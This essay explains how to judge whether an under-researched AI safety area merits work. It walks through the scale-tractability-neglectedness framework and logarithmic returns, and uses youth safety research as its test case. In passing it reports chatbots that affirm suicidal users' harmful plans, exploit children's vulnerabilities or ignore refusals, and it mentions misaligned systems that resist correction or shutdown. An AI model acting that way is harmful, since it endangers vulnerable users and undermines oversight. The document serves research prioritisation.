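# How to judge whether an under-researched area of AI safety deserves attention, with youth safety as the test case

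## What it means for an AI safety problem to be under-researched

AI safety researchers try to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, but they spread their effort very unevenly across topics. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* surveyed every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026 and counted 2,328 safety papers. Of these, 657 dealt with interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers by examining its internal computations), 3 with biological risk and 2 with the welfare of AI systems.

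Calling a problem under-researched means that an extra researcher or grant would do more good there than wherever it would otherwise go. This is a stronger claim than saying that its literature is small, and a paper count alone, even one as low as 3 or 2, cannot establish it. Papers often open by pointing to a small literature. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), for instance, presents a new benchmark (a fixed set of tests with a scoring rule) after observing that child-specific AI safety research is "still lacking". That may well be true, but it doesn't show that extra work would do more good there than elsewhere.

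### What AI safety covers

Part of AI safety research deals with misaligned models, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In the extreme case, people can no longer correct the system or switch it off. Another part deals with misuse, where the system does what a user asks and the user intends harm, such as a cyber attack, a pathogen, or a fake nude image of a classmate. A third part deals with ordinary use that goes wrong, such as a chatbot agreeing with a suicidal user's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) covers all three in one research agenda, drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It gives child safety and mental health their own headings, alongside biological weapons and loss of control.

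Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, contrast two definitions of the field. On the "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. Many researchers seem to accept the wide definition when they state one, but write mission statements and introductory texts that fit the narrow one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the wide definition because a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom policymakers treat as experts and which projects get priority. Useful work just outside the boundary therefore gets fewer readers, less influence on policy and lower priority. However, a wide definition makes it hard to decide where the field ends. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) illustrates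 this with an old puzzle about whether air pollution counts as a matter of car safety.

Public bodies have had to decide in practice which problems count as AI safety. When the UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the prime minister promised work on everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's remit but listed child sexual abuse alongside chemical weapons, cyber attacks and fraud. The letter does not mention chatbots that harm the teenagers who talk to them.

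*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm. This covers a chatbot that unintentionally harms a child, but not an offender who deliberately generates abuse images. So whether child protection belongs in AI safety depends partly on which kind of child protection is meant.

How narrow the field appears also depends on how safety is defined. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) sorted 69,290 conference papers and found that 11% of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers. Some of that difference comes from the sorting rule, because each paper could go into only one class and the ethics class covered harm to people and groups. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mainly peer-reviewed work, used a broader definition of safety and found a much broader field.

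The total number of AI safety papers also depends on the definition used. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research that helps AI systems do their job with minimal side effects in real conditions. Using that definition, ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one US-based author, though it also covers far more than three conferences.

### Five reasons for a thin literature

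Sometimes a problem is under-researched because nobody has noticed it. Casper and Mindermann report that chatbots have played a part in suicides and other incidents among vulnerable people, in some cases by confirming harmful beliefs and supporting harmful plans. One remedy they propose is fast, broad screening before release to catch risks that a model's developers don't know about. If the harm is real, an unnoticed problem is the best kind to work on, because nobody has examined it and given up, and the easy results haven't been found yet. This opportunity doesn't last long once lawsuits and headlines draw attention to the problem.

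A second possibility is that people looked at the problem and judged it unimportant, or less important than something else. Silva recounts that in 2023 *Rolling Stone* asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, about the risks that other researchers had raised in language models. Hinton replied that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Someone who agrees will leave bias to others. The resulting gap is worth filling only if that judgement is wrong or rests on values the newcomer does not share. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* warns more generally that other funders may know something about a cause that you don't. It advises looking for causes that people neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do.

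Distress is one such reason in research on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because exposure to the material can traumatise researchers. The area also has a reputation for being hopeless. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, acknowledge the view that AI-generated CSAM cannot be stopped. The view is understandable because researchers cannot inspect the data or test a model in the usual way. Most countries make it illegal to hold the material, even for research, and US law also forbids deliberately generating it.

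Kale and colleagues nevertheless list 15 open problems and show how lawful substitute data can help with some of them. They trained image models on photographs of blonde people and, separately, of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce images of blonde people in glasses without having seen an example. The same mechanism could let a model combine harmless pictures of children with adult pornography. Researchers normally have reason to avoid a problem judged hopeless, but that judgment is a reason to work on it for someone who has a method, or lawful access to data, that earlier researchers lacked.

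Research on a problem may also exist under another name. *LLM Safety for Children* (2025) notes that much of the research on children and technology concerns television, video games, mobile phones and social media, which a search for "AI safety" will miss. The same thing happens within AI research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped more than 6,000 papers and describes safety and ethics researchers working in parallel with little exchange. Silva found 254 papers focused on race, only 3 of which described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. *Unintentional AI safety research* argues for searching outside the field for this reason. A newcomer who finds such a literature doesn't need to start from nothing, though there may still be the smaller job of bringing the results into AI safety.

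Finally, people may have done the work but not published it, or published it where a search would miss it. By its own account, the conference survey misses workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of AI safety research appears. Its count of 9 papers on control (techniques for using an AI system safely even if it is misaligned) is therefore weak evidence about how much control research exists. Companies hold back more. According to Kale and colleagues, developers usually disclose only high-level descriptions of their safeguards, while AI providers can see directly how offenders misuse their platforms. Repeating a company's private work adds little for that company, but a public version can be worth making because regulators, parents and smaller developers have no access to the original. It is sensible to ask insiders what work already exists before starting.

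### The value of one more researcher

Even when a problem is enormous, another researcher may add little. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, compares research to picking fruit, where the first people take what hangs lowest and each later arrival has to climb higher for less. For someone choosing a problem, the important measure is marginal value, the good that one more unit of work would do given the work already under way.

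This can differ greatly from total importance, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose problem A causes 1,000 units of harm and has 500 researchers, while problem B causes 100 units and has 5. Suppose doubling the researchers on either problem would remove a tenth of its harm.

- Doubling A takes 500 more people and removes 100 units, or 0.2 units per newcomer.
- Doubling B takes 5 more people and removes 10 units, or 2 units per newcomer.

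A newcomer does ten times as much good on B as on A, even though A is ten times as big a problem. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If B were so difficult that doubling its workforce removed only a hundredth of its harm, each newcomer would prevent 0.2 units, the same as on A. The same would be true if B already had 50 researchers, because doubling its workforce would then take 50 more people to remove the same 10 units.

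The pattern can also fail when almost nobody works on an area. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, points out that the first people to arrive have no earlier results to build on and no mentors, and must persuade people who have never heard of the problem to care about it. Their early effort therefore goes into setting up the field. In the example, the first of B's five researchers might have achieved very little alone.

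### Who is asking

This set-up work is hardest for a student choosing a topic, who has limited time, needs a supervisor who knows the subject, and has to finish something that examiners can assess. But a student gives up little by choosing one topic over another. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* adds personal fit to its list of factors, meaning how productive a particular person would be on a problem. For a student, personal fit can easily outweigh a moderate difference in how crowded two problems are.

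An established researcher who moves to a new area has more to lose. They mainly give up the work they would have done by staying, but their first few years will also be slow while they learn. The best candidates are people whose skills transfer. For example, someone who studies how to stop users from retraining open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) for harmful purposes could turn to the problem of "nudifying" apps without learning a new set of skills, because the makers of those apps do that kind of retraining.

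A funder's position is different again because a grant can change how crowded the field is. One student joining problem B barely changes the numbers above, but a funder could take it from 5 researchers to 50 and so use up problem B's advantage. A funder can also pay for things an empty field lacks, such as secure access to data, but only if there are capable people to hire.

It is harder for a funder to judge what would have happened without its money. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that the conference survey could check, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the survey's list, so much research evidently goes ahead without them. It is also hard to find out who is already working on what. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* (2026) describes looking for a tracker of how much time people spend on each kind of AI safety work and finding none.

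### Youth safety as a test case

Youth safety means protecting people under 18 from harm involving AI, including sexual exploitation, harmful conversations and effects on development. It is a good test case because the evidence is substantial and people still disagree about what to conclude from it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), for example, draws on 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. The amount of attention the area receives is changing quickly. Reed's *We Make Sure Kids’ Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (2026) complained that the world's dozen or so national safety institutes look mainly at national security, but it also announced a new youth institute, which opened with $20 million a year according to Duffy's *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*. Experts disagree about whether a lack of research is what limits progress.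 Casper and Mindermann call the science on child safety and image-based abuse "comparatively mature" and see adoption as the main constraint, while Kale and colleagues list 15 open problems. Test results are also disputed. Common Sense Media, the watchdog behind the new institute, found that most of the safeguards it tested in ChatGPT for Teens did not work, but OpenAI objected to its methods (KJZZ, *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). People also disagree about priorities. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* suggests that safety testing introduced to protect children could help with catastrophic risks, while Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, fears that narrow fixes such as age limits would waste a rare chance for broader rules.

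Judging whether youth safety deserves attention takes several steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones. Researchers first need a rule for combining scale, tractability and neglectedness, which multiply to give marginal value, and a definition of the problem precise enough to measure. They can then count the existing research, across AI safety as a whole and then on young people, and estimate the harm. Next they have to judge whether more research would reduce that harm, and compare the benefit with what the same effort could do about catastrophic risks. They choose a project last, and this needs its own step because many projects on a worthwhile problem may not be worth doing.

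## How scale, tractability and neglectedness combine

Funders who choose between causes often judge each one by its scale, tractability and neglectedness. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed this test around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for new causes to fund. His early version, in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (2012), was to list every cause a philanthropist might take up and choose among them by only two criteria, "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013), he planned to ask three questions about every cause: what the problem is, what people could do about it, and who else is working on it.

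By the time of *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), these questions had become three criteria, which Karnofsky called importance, tractability and crowdedness. The grades were rough, because Karnofsky thought GiveWell could tell an enormously important policy area from a reasonably important one but could say little beyond that. The criteria also overlapped, since the value of a victory is hard to estimate without some idea of which victories are possible, and a gap in existing efforts is a reason to expect progress. So Karnofsky looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and compared well on the other two with other causes that stood out in a similar way, rather than multiplying scores.

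### From grades to a formula

Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher, turned the grades into quantities in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted the result. *ITN framework*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this history (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness). The formal version has three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
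- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three together cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", because each appears once on the top and once on the bottom. This leaves good done ÷ extra person or dollar, which is marginal value.

For the invented problems A (1,000 units of harm, 500 researchers) and B (100 units, 5 researchers), the three ratios give the same values per newcomer as before.

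| | Scale (units of harm per 1% solved) | Tractability (% solved per 1% more researchers) | Neglectedness (% increase per newcomer) | Product (units removed per newcomer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Problem B | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale because problems differ so much. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors. A problem gets 6 points for tractability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 4 points if doubling would solve 1%. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when two totals differ by at least 4 points, a hundredfold difference. It treats 3 points, or about thirtyfold, as a close call. It also doubts the 10,000-fold differences that its scores sometimes produce, since a very high score may just reflect a mistake.

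According to figures in *Strategic Cause Selection*, by the funder Coefficient Giving, cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. If we measure scale by deaths and assume the two fields are equally tractable, an extra dollar looks about 12 times as valuable in tuberculosis research as in cancer research. The extra dollar would be equally valuable in both if cancer research were about 12 times as tractable. Judging whether a difference that large is plausible usually starts with an assumption about returns to research funding.

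### Why returns might be logarithmic

Returns are logarithmic when every doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. Going from 5 researchers to 10 then achieves about as much as going from 500 to 1,000. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt argues that we should expect such returns when we don't know how hard a problem is.

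Suppose a problem has a difficulty D, measured in resources. Until people have spent D they have nothing, and once they have spent it they have the whole solution. Suppose also that nobody knows D even to the nearest factor of ten, as with building an economical fusion reactor. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from x (the least the problem could plausibly take) to y (the most). The chance of success by the time people have spent z is then

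ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, suppose a problem might need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. That range contains four tenfold steps, and if success is equally likely to come in each, each has a 25% chance. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years takes 90 more, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 more, yet each raises the total chance of success by 25 percentage points. Each doubling within the range adds about 7.5 points. The expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the problem will end up either solved or unsolved.

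The chance that one extra unit of work succeeds is the slope of this curve, 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)). This chance is inversely proportional to z, the work already done, which is why neglectedness belongs in the formula. The formula changes once people have tried and failed. If 1,000 researcher-years have produced no solution, that failure rules out the easiest half of the range, and the solution must now lie between 1,000 and 100,000 researcher-years if the original range was right. The chance for the next researcher-year becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z)), which is about 0.022%, up from 0.011%.

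Failure raises the odds because the calculation assumes that a solution exists somewhere in the range. If the problem may be impossible to solve, the estimate should be multiplied by the probability that it is solvable, which falls with each failure.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* points out that someone may give a problem middling odds of success because they think it could be either almost impossible or very easy. Extra work rarely matters in either case, so tractability is lower than the middling odds suggest, though Forethought thinks the correction is modest in the case it studied. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) warns against false precision. If someone assumes that a problem needs exactly 1,000 researcher-years and 990 are already on the way, their own ten will seem decisive. If the problem could instead need 100 or 10,000, those ten probably won't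 be decisive.

A research field contains many problems, so the argument needs a second step. Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field's problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable on average than easier ones, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Each tenfold band of difficulty then holds a similar number of problems with a similar total benefit, but solving them takes ten times the resources needed for the band before. The returns are again roughly logarithmic. The value of further work falls more slowly if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on everything at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations of 100 problems, doubling total spending from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of further work by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

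Cotton-Barratt collects some historical evidence for this pattern in a companion essay. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns. Drug approvals in the United States have also stayed roughly steady while spending grew exponentially, though it is unclear how much of this is due to the easy drugs having already been found.

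The pattern is least reliable at the very start and end of a field, and an under-researched area is usually near its start. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted the first-rate contributors to various fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. With square-root growth, doubling a field cuts the value of the next researcher by about 30% instead of 50%. Young fields would then stay attractive for longer than the formula implies. However, Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

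### The value of an extra dollar

A higher chance of success is not yet a measure of value. If one researcher doesn't solve a problem, somebody else may solve it later, so much of the benefit of extra work comes from getting the solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, builds this into a simple estimate:

value per extra dollar = pB ÷ (R × ln(y ÷ z))

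- R is the amount people now spend on the problem each year.
- B is the benefit that a solution would bring each year.
- z is the total that people have spent on the problem so far.
- y is some larger total, chosen by whoever makes the estimate.
- p is the probability of a solution by the time total spending reaches y.

Resources can also be counted in researcher-years, in which case the answer is the value of one more researcher-year.

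The derivation has four steps.

1. If people are spending R(n) dollars a year in the year when the solution arrives, one extra dollar today brings it forward by 1 ÷ R(n) of a year.
2. Having the solution that much sooner is worth B ÷ R(n).
3. Suppose spending grows at a steady rate f. Total spending then takes about ln(y ÷ z) ÷ f years to reach y. If belief about difficulty is even across orders of magnitude, each of those years has the same chance of success, p × f ÷ ln(y ÷ z).
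4. Multiply that chance by B ÷ R(n) for each year and add up the results. Later years count for less because R(n) has grown, and over a long period the values of B ÷ R(n) add up to about B ÷ (R × f). The growth rate f then cancels, leaving the formula above.

Cotton-Barratt's example is nuclear fusion. A quick search suggested spending of about $1.5 billion a year, which Cotton-Barratt raised to R = $5 billion to allow for contributions other than money. The benefit, B = $1,000 billion a year, is a guess at a bit over 1% of the world economy. Cotton-Barratt also assumed a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times today's total, so p = 0.5, y ÷ z = 100 and ln(100) is about 4.6. The estimate is

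(0.5 × $1,000 billion) ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22 of benefit per extra dollar.

A result this far above $1 suggests that the world may spend too little on fusion and that a more careful calculation would be worth doing.

In the formula, B is scale, 1 ÷ R is neglectedness, and p ÷ ln(y ÷ z) is tractability. Cotton-Barratt did not set out to reproduce the existing framework, and takes the match as some evidence that the framework is sound.

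The logarithm also makes the estimate much less sensitive to one of the hardest guesses, which is how much more work fusion needs. If fusion needed 10,000 times the spending so far instead of 100 times, the answer would fall only from $22 to $11. If it needed just 10 times, the answer would rise to $43. A thousandfold difference in the guess changes the result by a factor of four. By contrast, the estimate is proportional to p and B and inversely proportional to R, so doubling R halves it. If the chance of success is 5% instead of 50%, the estimate falls to about $2 per dollar.

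*Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* advises including unpaid work in R, along with a share of any neighbouring research that helps indirectly. A solution should also be plausible within a decade or two, so the formula would suit a vaccine better than interstellar travel. The model assumes that other funders won't react to the extra dollar, but they might follow it into the field or decide that the field no longer needs their money.

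Cotton-Barratt thinks the modelling assumptions usually introduce no more than a two- or threefold error. The inputs can cause much larger errors. A worked example in the comments under *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates* puts the cost of research to slow ageing at roughly $110 per year of healthy life, using R = $1 billion, B = 250 million years of healthy life, p = 0.2 and y ÷ z = 300. The commenter added that their previous attempt at the same problem had come out a couple of orders of magnitude more favourable. Anyone using the formula should therefore try several plausible sets of inputs before trusting a ranking.

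### How much tractability can vary

Disagreements about priorities are often about tractability. One person says a problem is 300 times as large as another, and a second replies that it may also be 100 times harder to make progress on. Kwa (2022) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that this reply is a much stronger claim than it sounds.

1. Take as a baseline a problem where doubling the resources would solve 10% of it, or give a 10% chance of solving it.
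2. Assume logarithmic returns, so that each further doubling achieves the same again.
3. A problem ten times less tractable gains only 1% per doubling. Solving 10% of it would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources.
4. Most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than that. With 1,000 times the resources, Kwa thinks, humanity would have had far better than a 10% chance of founding a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2022.
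5. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved by one doubling. Opportunities like this are rare among problems that are also large and neglected.
6. Most problems worth considering therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, which is a hundredfold range.

If Kwa is right, a claim that one problem is 100 times more tractable than another puts the two at opposite ends of the range of tractability. Scale and neglectedness vary far more (the 80,000 Hours scoring tables allow eight orders of magnitude for scale and six for neglectedness), so they will often decide a comparison. But a difference in tractability could still reverse a smaller gap, such as the twelvefold advantage of tuberculosis research over cancer research, which falls well inside Kwa's range.

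Step 4 depends on intuition, which one commenter tested using the hours a high-school student would need to solve various mathematical problems. The times ran from about 10 hours for a long piece of arithmetic to more than 100,000 for a question far ahead of its time. This spread of four orders of magnitude shrinks to two only when the very easy and very hard problems are left out, so the hundredfold range depends partly on which problems people choose to compare.

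Kwa also lists cases where the argument fails. Some problems have linear returns. If your backyard is full of rubbish, each extra dollar you pay a haulier removes about the same amount until it has all gone, however much you have already spent. For these problems, it makes sense to measure the share of the problem that each dollar solves. In other cases, the next doubling achieves unusually little. A comment under Kwa's essay gives the example of the Covid-19 vaccine, where going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing because neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have achieved a lot.

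Other problems may have no solution, or nobody may know how to approach them. Physicists don't research teleportation because the laws of physics may forbid it, and even if they don't, nobody would know where to begin. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for the same reason, however valuable success would have been. Another exception, raised in the comments, is problems where nobody can tell whether an intervention helps or harms. One commenter gives the example of trying to improve the lives of wild animals.

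The most important exception for an under-researched area is a field with almost nobody in it. A commenter who had investigated adaptation to extreme heat found no organisation working on it and concluded that there was nowhere to spend money. An empty field may also have a hidden barrier. For instance, someone might have an excellent plan to reduce air pollution in China but be unable to pay for it because of rules on foreign funding. In these cases high neglectedness is a sign of low tractability, and treating the two as independent makes the problem look more promising than it is.

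Coefficient Giving's experience partly answers this objection. It reports that the first dollars into a neglected field can go especially far, and that a problem that looks intractable in year two may be tractable by year five. But it also makes multi-year commitments, and it delays entering some areas when it can't find the right person to lead the work. A neglected field therefore suits a funder that can wait and recruit better than one that must spend its money this year. The objection is weaker for researchers, who can supply the missing labour themselves but still need funding.

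### Objections to the formula

John Halstead argued in 2019 that the formula can be pointless even when it is correct. In Problem B, anyone who knows that five more researchers would remove 10 units of harm can divide 10 by 5 to get 2 units per researcher. Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the same answer but takes more steps. People who already know all three factors also know the cost-effectiveness, so they don't need to work out neglectedness separately.

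The usual reply is that the parts are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. Cotton-Barratt defended the factorisation this way in a 2016 talk, *Prospecting for Gold*, while calling it "mathematically trivial". The defence seems right for scale and neglectedness. A researcher can estimate the harm a problem causes, and count the people working on it, without any opinion about what the next person would achieve. Estimating tractability does require such an opinion, so the formula adds information only if that estimate has a source other than the conclusion, such as the record of similar research. Otherwise the calculation restates an author's existing opinion as numbers, which *ITN 201* (2025), a guide to the framework's pitfalls, calls "conclusion-laundering".

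Halstead suggested defining tractability as the share of a problem that one more unit of resources solves, and treating neglectedness as just one of the things that affect it. You would first rank problems by scale relative to the resources they already receive. You would then ask whether anything else, such as political opposition or the need for many parties to cooperate, matters enough to overturn the ranking. Going by Kwa's argument, a rough threshold is that a lead of several hundredfold will probably survive this second step, while a tenfold lead may not.

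*Against neglectedness* (2017) makes the same complaint about cancelling terms as part of a broader attack, arguing that any quantity could be inserted and cancelled in the same way. It adds that the formula breaks down for a problem nobody works on, since any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms. A commenter replied that the framework is meant for additions that are small compared with existing resources, and that an empty field calls for absolute numbers instead. 80,000 Hours avoids the difficulty by assuming that any problem already receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

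The essay's next objection is that some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield almost no benefit until the last piece is in place. If a breakthrough needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally and diminishing returns are irrelevant. This is correct when people know how much work is needed. When they don't, Cotton-Barratt's derivation applies, because it starts from this kind of all-or-nothing problem and still produces logarithmic returns in expectation. The objection is therefore strongest for engineering tasks that need a known amount of work and weakest for open research questions.

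The essay also argues that people may not take the best opportunities first. By the essay's count, only 4 of the 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list focus on factory farming, which many effective altruists would consider the most important near-term issue in that area. If a crowded field is this badly organised, a clear-headed newcomer could still find excellent work in it. One reply was that even people who choose at random use up some of the best opportunities, so the value of the remaining ones still falls as more people arrive. That fall may be slow, though. The essay seems right that a large budget is weak evidence against entering a field, and that you would learn more from an hour spent finding out what the budget pays for.

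It criticises 80,000 Hours for listing the US government's $8 billion a year of spending on climate change as an argument against working on it. Part of this dispute comes from asking two different questions, which Cotton-Barratt's talk separates: how much the world should spend on a problem in total, and how much good the next dollar would do. Climate change could deserve one of the largest budgets in the world and still be a poor choice for one more donor. However, the size of the existing budget alone doesn't show that it is a poor choice, because returns might not fall noticeably until spending is far higher.

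Some of these objections apply to the assumption of diminishing returns, not to the formula itself. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) notes that the three ratios are an instance of the chain rule in calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. A field with high start-up costs could have rising returns at first and falling returns later, and the multiplication would still be valid at every point. But tractability would change along the curve, so it would no longer be safe to reuse a figure from another stage or problem. For cases like this, William MacAskill and two co-authors later replaced neglectedness with "leverage", a factor for how the work already being done affects the value of more work.

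### When a direct estimate is better

A direct estimate divides what a particular project would achieve by its cost. It doesn't require figures for the size of the whole problem or total spending on it, or an assumption about diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours recommends this approach when studies of past interventions exist and the options aim for the same outcome, as when health economists compare treatments by their cost per year of healthy life. It finds the approach very hard to use for political advocacy, because circumstances keep changing, and for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take.

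*ITN 201* similarly considers the three-factor estimate useful for quick comparisons of narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, but less reliable as problems become broader, more speculative or more different from one another. A common error is to define the problem differently for different factors, for example by measuring the harm from a broad problem but counting only the researchers working on a narrow part of it.

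The two methods can also be used in sequence, as Coefficient Giving's work on lead poisoning shows. Lead causes more than 1.5 million deaths a year but attracted only $10–15 million a year in philanthropic funding before the organisation launched a dedicated fund in 2024. Malaria and tuberculosis, with a similar burden of disease, attracted about 100 times as much. That comparison was enough to mark lead as worth investigating, but choosing which projects to fund required evidence on specific measures. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the authorities acted, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. A funder can use a result like this to estimate the cost per child of a similar campaign elsewhere, without using the formula.

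## Defining the problem before estimating anything

An estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 just because the definition of the problem changed partway through the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that online sexual exploitation of children causes 1,000 units of harm a year and 500 researchers study it. AI-generated images account for 50 of those units, and 5 of the researchers study them. Suppose also that doubling the number of researchers on either problem would remove a tenth of its harm.

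| Harm counted | Researchers counted | Units removed per newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| All online exploitation (1,000) | All 500 | 0.2 |
| AI-generated images (50) | 5 | 1 |
| All online exploitation (1,000) | 5 | 20 |

The first two rows are consistent and show that a neglected part of a crowded field can deserve more attention than the whole field. The third row combines the harm from the broad problem with the number of researchers working on the narrow one. Its result is impossible, because five newcomers would have to remove 100 units of harm from a problem that causes only 50.

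### Two boundary errors

*ITN 201* illustrates this mismatch with the effort to improve how institutions make decisions. Someone might measure the benefit of saner governments and companies but count only the people who describe their work as "improving institutional decision-making". Many others also make institutions saner, and they may already have made the easiest improvements.

People make this mistake when they count only one approach to a problem or don't know about work outside their own circle. They may also overlook past work, or work that others are about to do. Youth safety is especially prone to this mistake because so much of the relevant work goes under other names.

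One remedy is to choose the work first and use it to define the problem's boundary. A researcher who wants to stop image models from producing abuse images should count only the harm that this would prevent. Another remedy is to keep the broad definition of harm and count everyone whose work reduces it. Either works if the boundary stays the same throughout. Even the narrow count should include a share of related work that helps, such as better methods for identifying victims.

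The second error is to widen a problem by adding parts that nobody can solve. *ITN 201* illustrates it with a vaccination programme:

1. The original problem is to vaccinate 100 people. Suppose that doubling the budget would reach 10 more of them, or 10% of the problem.
2. Someone adds 100,000 unvaccinated people in a war zone, whom the programme has no way to reach. The scale of the problem rises about 1,000 times.
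3. Hardly anyone is spending money on the added group, so neglectedness stays about the same.
4. The estimator relies on Kwa's hundredfold range and lowers tractability by at most 100 times.
5. Dividing 1,000 by 100 gives 10. An extra dollar now looks at least ten times as valuable as before.

The gain is false because the extra dollar still vaccinates the same ten people, who are 10% of the original 100 but only about 0.01% of the new total of 100,100. Tractability therefore falls by a factor of about 1,000, which cancels the increase in scale. Kwa's range doesn't apply to people the programme cannot reach.

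The same thing could easily happen in youth safety. A team that tests how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers might describe its problem as "the effect of AI on childhood". This would add hundreds of millions of children to the estimated scale of the problem without changing the tests the team runs. The safest check is to ask what work the next dollar would fund or the next researcher would do, and to count only the harm that such work could reduce.

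A broad definition makes sense when one intervention helps with many parts of a problem. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 500 questions, with and without an instruction saying that the user was aged 7 to 11. The instruction raised the average score by 1.67 points on a five-point scale, with gains across different types of risk. "Helping chatbots recognise when they are talking to a child" could be a sensible broad problem, although the experiment shows only what happens once a model has been told the user's age.

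### What the 2025 youth taxonomy covers

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) defines youth safety as covering harm from both using AI systems and being exposed to them. Including exposure matters because a girl whose classmate uses AI to make a fake nude image of her may never have used AI herself. The definition also covers AI in schools, homes, care and public services, as well as chatbots and image generators.

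That is too broad to estimate in one go. The most detailed list of what could go wrong comes from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth*, who drew on three sources:

- 30,305 Reddit posts and comments about young people and generative AI, from September to December 2024.
- 153 incidents from two public databases. A keyword search found 781, of which 261 concerned risks to young people, and the researchers then dropped 108 that did not involve generative AI.
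- 344 chat logs from 11 participants, whom the team recruited from among teenagers aged 13 to 17 and adults aged 18 to 25.

Three researchers read a fifth of the Reddit material and labelled each specific risk they found. They compared their labels, settled disagreements and divided up the remaining material. They then applied their list of risks to the incidents and the chat logs, adding new risks as they found them. Some risks appeared in only one source. For example, the researchers found chatbots exploiting a young user's developmental vulnerabilities only in the chat logs.

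The result was 84 specific risks, which the researchers sorted into 15 intermediate categories and then six groups:

- **Mental wellbeing:** emotional dependence on a chatbot, or replies that make self-harm seem normal.
- **Behavioural and social development:** a chatbot that encourages lying, or ignores a refusal during role play.
- **Toxicity:** sexual, violent or insulting content that the user did not ask for.
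- **Misuse and exploitation:** fake nude images, scams, and false information that people rely on.
- **Bias and discrimination:** slurs and stereotypes.
- **Privacy:** leaked personal data, or a chatbot that presses a child for personal details.

Yu and colleagues also describe four pathways by which the harm comes about.

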